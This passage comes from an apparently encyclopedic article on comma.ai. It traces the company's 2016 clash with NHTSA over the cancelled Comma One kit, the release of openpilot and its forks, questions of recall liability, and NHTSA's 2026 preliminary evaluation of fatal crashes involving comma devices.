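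Critics also raised the question of unequal treatment. SemiWiki wondered whether NHTSA would now exert "veto power" over carmakers' systems as well, and Templeton asked whether Tesla had ever received such a letter. NHTSA was already investigating Tesla over a fatal crash in Florida that May, in which a car on Autopilot drove under a truck's trailer, and it sent the company special orders later. But it pursued Tesla only after the product was on the road. One can defend the difference because a delay before launch takes nothing away from existing customers, though Comma still had to explain itself before selling anything.

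Roy's version of the complaint is harder to answer. He had just tried ten carmakers' systems and found that most did not indicate to the driver when they were on, let alone when they were shutting off. If NHTSA was worried about drivers misjudging what their cars could do, it also had reason to ask about those systems, which customers already had.

### Was the order the cause or the excuse?

The timing suggests that the order caused the cancellation. Hotz was promoting the kit on stage six weeks before the order, and comma.ai was defending the kit's legality a week before it. He cancelled the kit as soon as the letter arrived. Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016) and NHTSA's spokesman both described the decision as voluntary. Legally it was, but the order could still have caused it.

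Several commentators suspected that the order had given Hotz a way out. The Truth About Cars suggested that he was using it to drop "a product that's far from complete", but added that his ego might equally explain his reaction. Griffith noted that his year-end deadline was close and that the company had fewer than a dozen employees. Cruise Automation, a rival startup, had abandoned a similar kit once its founders realised how many car models they would have to fit. If comma.ai was already planning to change course, she wrote, NHTSA had provided "a convenient excuse". She offered this as a possibility and had no evidence that comma.ai had such a plan before the letter.

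At his press conference, Hotz denied the rumours that his investors had pulled their funding and that the Comma One was vaporware, a product that exists only in its publicity. He was right that it was not vaporware, since Roy and The Verge had both ridden in a working prototype. The Verge found that summer that it held its lane well on the highway but had trouble with on- and off-ramps and did less well in the city.

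The prototype worked, but the best evidence that the kit was unfinished comes from Hotz and his admirers. Hotz complained mainly that NHTSA wanted a user manual too early, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to ship by the end of the year. Roy, who defended the kit warmly, reported that Hotz still meant to add visual warnings before launch and had planned only a limited run for testers that year. Roy speculated that Hotz had been annoyed and insulted, remembered being sued by Sony, and decided to treat the letter as "a blessing in disguise".

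Roy's guess fits the evidence better than either of the simpler accounts. Without the order, Hotz would probably have given a few rough kits to Bay Area testers around the end of the year. Once it arrived, he had to either swear to the safety of an unfinished device or give up a launch that was going to be small anyway. He lost little by giving it up. He had taken no pre-orders, so he had no customers to refund, and he kept both the software and his investors. He told Korosec that Andreessen Horowitz "loved" the idea of giving the code away, although he had expected to have to fight for it.

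## From the cancelled kit to openpilot and the 2026 investigation

On 30 November 2016, nearly five weeks after cancelling the Comma One, Hotz released its driving software, openpilot, as free open-source code. He also published plans for the Comma Neo, a phone-based device that owners could build themselves. Giving the code away seemed to be a way to avoid needing the lawyers he said he could not afford. The code comes with a notice that describes openpilot as research software, not a product, and makes users responsible for obeying local laws.

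Comma.ai returned to hardware in 2017 with Panda, an adapter that plugs into a car and collects its data, as Fortune reported that August. By 2020 it had a ready-made device, the comma two, and the comma three and 3X followed. According to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), an article from the Chinese motor trade press, the company launched the comma four in 2025 and builds it in San Diego with a few dozen staff. The comma four costs $999, the same price as the cancelled kit, but the driving functions no longer need a subscription.

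The owner removes some trim near the rear-view mirror, unplugs the car's own front camera, connects a cable made for that model and fixes the device to the windscreen. Comma.ai says this takes about 15 minutes. The mirror stays in place, so NHTSA's 2016 questions about it no longer apply. The owner also loads the software. *openpilot Documentation* describes a setup screen where the owner of a comma 3 or 3X enters either comma.ai's web address for openpilot or another address for custom software.

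In 2016 the company listed one model as definitely compatible. It now claims more than 30,000 cars on the road, and TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* puts the number of supported models at over 350, from 27 carmakers. Openpilot controls both steering and speed in some of these models, but in others it only steers, and the car's own adaptive cruise control still does the braking.

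### Who is the manufacturer?

The Safety Act may still apply to code that is given away. Its definition of motor vehicle equipment includes a part "manufactured or sold" to improve a vehicle or as an addition to one, so a part can qualify even if nobody pays for it. NHTSA had already rejected the argument that software is not equipment in its 2016 bulletin. Hotz's better argument would have been that source code is more like a set of plans than a part, because it does nothing until someone loads it onto a device and connects the device to a car. At the end of 2016, owners did this themselves. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

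Comma.ai weakened the argument when it started selling devices. The comma four is plainly equipment, and the company advertises it by describing what openpilot can do. It makes little difference that customers download the software after buying the device, because hardly anyone would buy the device without it.

Forks, which are modified versions of open-source software published by someone other than the original developer, make the question harder. Developers of openpilot forks can change the screen layout, driving functions, neural network and control logic, so two identical comma fours may drive quite differently. Comma.ai prohibits forks from disabling or weakening driver monitoring or removing the limits on abnormal control commands, and it requires forks that change certain safety code to still pass its tests. But as 汽车商业评论 points out, publishing rules does not guarantee that every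 device follows them.

If a car running a fork crashes because of a fault in a feature that the fork's developer added, the developer seems responsible. If the fault is in a part that the developer copied unchanged, such as the neural network, responsibility goes back to comma.ai. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but the developer may be unable to carry out a recall. A manufacturer has to notify owners of a defective product and fix it free of charge. A volunteer who publishes a fork may fit the legal description of a manufacturer and still have no customer list, no money and no way to do either. The car's owner is an even less likely candidate, because recall duties make little sense for someone who has altered one car.

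That leaves comma.ai as the only party that could realistically carry out a recall, even for a fault in someone else's code. The company built a device that accepts software from any web address and wrote rules for people who modify openpilot, so it can hardly say that it did not expect modifications. It could still object that computer makers are not responsible for every program their customers install. However, NHTSA already holds makers responsible for misuse they could have foreseen, and it could extend that reasoning to foreseeable forks, though it has not yet said that it will.

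### The Standing General Order

The 2016 special order went to one company about one unsold product. In June 2021 NHTSA used the same statutory power to issue a Standing General Order, which requires makers of automated and Level 2 systems, including equipment makers as well as carmakers, to report certain crashes on an ongoing basis. A company must report a crash if its system was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough, for example if someone died or went to hospital. In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and dropping Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle needed towing.

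These reports helped bring comma.ai back to NHTSA's attention. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the agency learned of the five crashes from Standing General Order reports, a consumer complaint and its own contacts with police. He found four of the agency's five report numbers in the public crash data.

The order depends on companies finding out about crashes, and they often don't. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives the example of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free system. Ford learned of one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other in Philadelphia after a month, when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) contacted the company. The NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot order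 recalls. In its report on the two crashes, NTSB (2026) criticised the lack of any federal requirement for partial automation systems to record data. Comma.ai's devices upload some driving data by default, which may help the company detect crashes, but owners can turn this off.

### Preliminary evaluation PE26007

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation opened preliminary evaluation PE26007 into comma.ai's openpilot and an estimated 30,000 comma three, comma 3X and comma four devices. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of a formal defect investigation. NHTSA can close it, upgrade it to an engineering analysis or obtain a recall.

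NHTSA listed five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured 11 others. (Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) gives 14 injuries because it includes the dead.) After an early review of the data, the agency thought openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

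The best-documented crash happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, matched NHTSA's entry to a Louisiana police account. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty, marked Gonzales Police Department car in the left lane. The police car had its warning lights on while officers dealt with an earlier accident. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died.

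Comma.ai told NHTSA that the Toyota's device appeared to be running third-party software. IT之家 identifies it as FrogPilot, a fork of openpilot. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026) says forks bypass some of the official version's safety restrictions, but it does not connect any change in FrogPilot to this crash. FrogPilot may instead have inherited a weakness from openpilot. To find out, NHTSA would need to know which version the car was running, what its developer had changed, and whether the official software would have stopped in the same situation.

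汽车商业评论 describes two more of the crashes. In September 2025, a 2020 Honda Accord hit a vehicle ahead of it on a Missouri highway at about 82 miles per hour, causing serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court papers, said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 and fallen asleep. In July 2026, a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped sedan near Mona, Utah, at about 56 miles per hour. Little is known about the second fatal crash, which killed one person. The only fatal crash in the public data Lambert searched is the one in Louisiana, so the missing fifth report must be about the second.

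Neither comma.ai nor Hotz, who stepped back from the daily running of the company in 2022, had answered TechCrunch's request for comment when the story appeared. No public response from either had surfaced by early December. The company's next blog post, on 23 October, announced a new version of openpilot. None of NHTSA's ten newest investigations, opened between 23 October and 19 November, is an engineering analysis of comma.ai's products. The agency normally sends the maker written questions during a preliminary evaluation, so comma.ai will probably have to answer some of the questions it left unanswered in 2016, now about a product that has a crash record.

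### Switched on or in control

NHTSA has confirmed that the comma system was "on or engaged" in "multiple crashes", but not in all five crashes, despite Carscoops' report that it had. A device that is on may only be recording video while a human drives. The Standing General Order's 30-second window adds to the uncertainty, since a company must report a crash even if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds before impact.

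Even when openpilot was engaged, it may not have been controlling the brakes. If it was only steering, the car's own cruise control should have slowed for the vehicle ahead, and a failure to do so would suggest a fault in the carmaker's system. Castillo (2026) raises this possibility for Rivian's electric trucks and SUVs in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*. Early users reported that openpilot relied on Rivian's radar to keep its distance, though Castillo had not checked whether it still does. NHTSA has not said which system controlled the speed in any of the five crashes.

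If openpilot did control the speed, this kind of failure would not be surprising, given the trouble with stationary vehicles that Templeton described in 2016. Comma.ai warns that openpilot may perform worse when a vehicle in the lane is not moving. Ford and Tesla have faced investigations over similar crashes.

The company also limits how hard openpilot can brake, and says it follows ISO 15622, the international standard for adaptive cruise control. At highway speeds the standard caps automatic braking at about 3.5 metres per second squared, less than half of what a car can manage on a dry road. From 82 miles per hour, the speed of the Missouri crash, a car braking at the cap needs about 190 metres to stop, compared with roughly 85 metres at 8 metres per second squared. The cap protects against the car braking hard for something that isn't there and being hit from behind. But it also means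 that the software has to recognise a stationary car very early, or the driver has to brake.

A sleeping driver cannot do that. Investigators will want to know whether openpilot's driver monitoring was working in the Missouri crash and what the device did when the driver failed to respond. Where openpilot controls the speed, it could slow the car. Where it only steers, it can sound a warning or stop steering, but losing steering at 80 miles per hour with the driver asleep could make things worse. A good answer from comma.ai would therefore have to vary by car model.

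### The "hands free" claim

NHTSA's opening document also quotes comma.ai's advertising, which promises "hands free driving for the car you already have", installation in 15 minutes, and software that can "drive for hours without intervention". The company's detailed instructions, however, require the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. Comma.ai was still using the slogan a month after the investigation opened.

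The advertising matters because of the agency's position on foreseeable misuse. In October 2016 comma.ai stressed that its kit would not make a car autonomous. Now that the company promises hours without intervention, it will find it harder to argue that it could not have expected drivers to stop paying attention. It also places few restrictions on where they use openpilot, which, according to 快科技, works on any road at set speeds of up to 90 miles per hour but does not recognise traffic lights or stop signs.

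In the company's defence, hands-free driving still requires drivers to watch the road, and Ford and General Motors sell hands-free systems on the same understanding. A camera that monitors the driver's face may also be a better check than a sensor in the steering wheel, which a driver can satisfy while looking at a phone. But the NTSB is sceptical of hands-free systems in general. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, said at the hearing on the Ford crashes that they are convenient but do not improve safety, because drivers rely on them too much and look at their phones and the car's screens instead of the road (Fortune (2026)). The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring and the government to set minimum standards.

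### Mileage and road tests

Comma.ai's main evidence on the other side is the distance driven with its devices. The company's website lists about 415 million miles, up from the roughly 5,000 that John Simpson criticised in 2016. Three deaths over that distance would be 0.7 per 100 million miles, below the US average of about 1.2 in 2024. But the total includes miles that the human drove alone. In 2025, when the company was advertising 100 million miles, it said openpilot had been engaged for 56% of them. If the same share applies to the current total, openpilot has driven about 232 million miles, and the rate rises to 1.3 deaths per 100 million, slightly above the average.

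Neither figure is a reliable crash rate. NHTSA has not established that openpilot was in control in both fatal crashes, and there may be others that nobody has reported. Even if the count is right, two crashes are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Assuming fatal crashes happen at random, the 95% confidence interval for the long-run rate runs from about an eighth of the observed rate to three and a half times it. The national average is also a poor comparison, because it includes old cars, drunk drivers and country roads, whereas people tend to use driver assistance in newer cars on highways, where deaths per mile are lower.

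Comparing openpilot with Autopilot or BlueCruise is also difficult. NHTSA's crash reports do not include the miles each system has driven, and a company that collects more data from its cars will learn of more crashes and report more of them. Comma.ai could look worse than a competitor because it knows more about its customers' accidents, or better because some customers have turned off data sharing. The mileage total also does not separate forks from the official software.

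Independent testing offers little help. Consumer Reports rated the comma two highly in a 2020 comparison of driver-assistance systems, as 汽车商业评论 notes. That was an achievement for a small company, but the software has changed a great deal since, and the comma two is not among the devices under investigation. Testers can judge how smoothly a system steers and how well it keeps the driver's attention, but fatal crashes are too rare to measure with a few test cars. A more useful test would be to drive cars running openpilot and its main forks towards a stationary dummy vehicle at highway speed, using models where openpilot controls the brakes and models where it does not. No results from such a test appear to be public.
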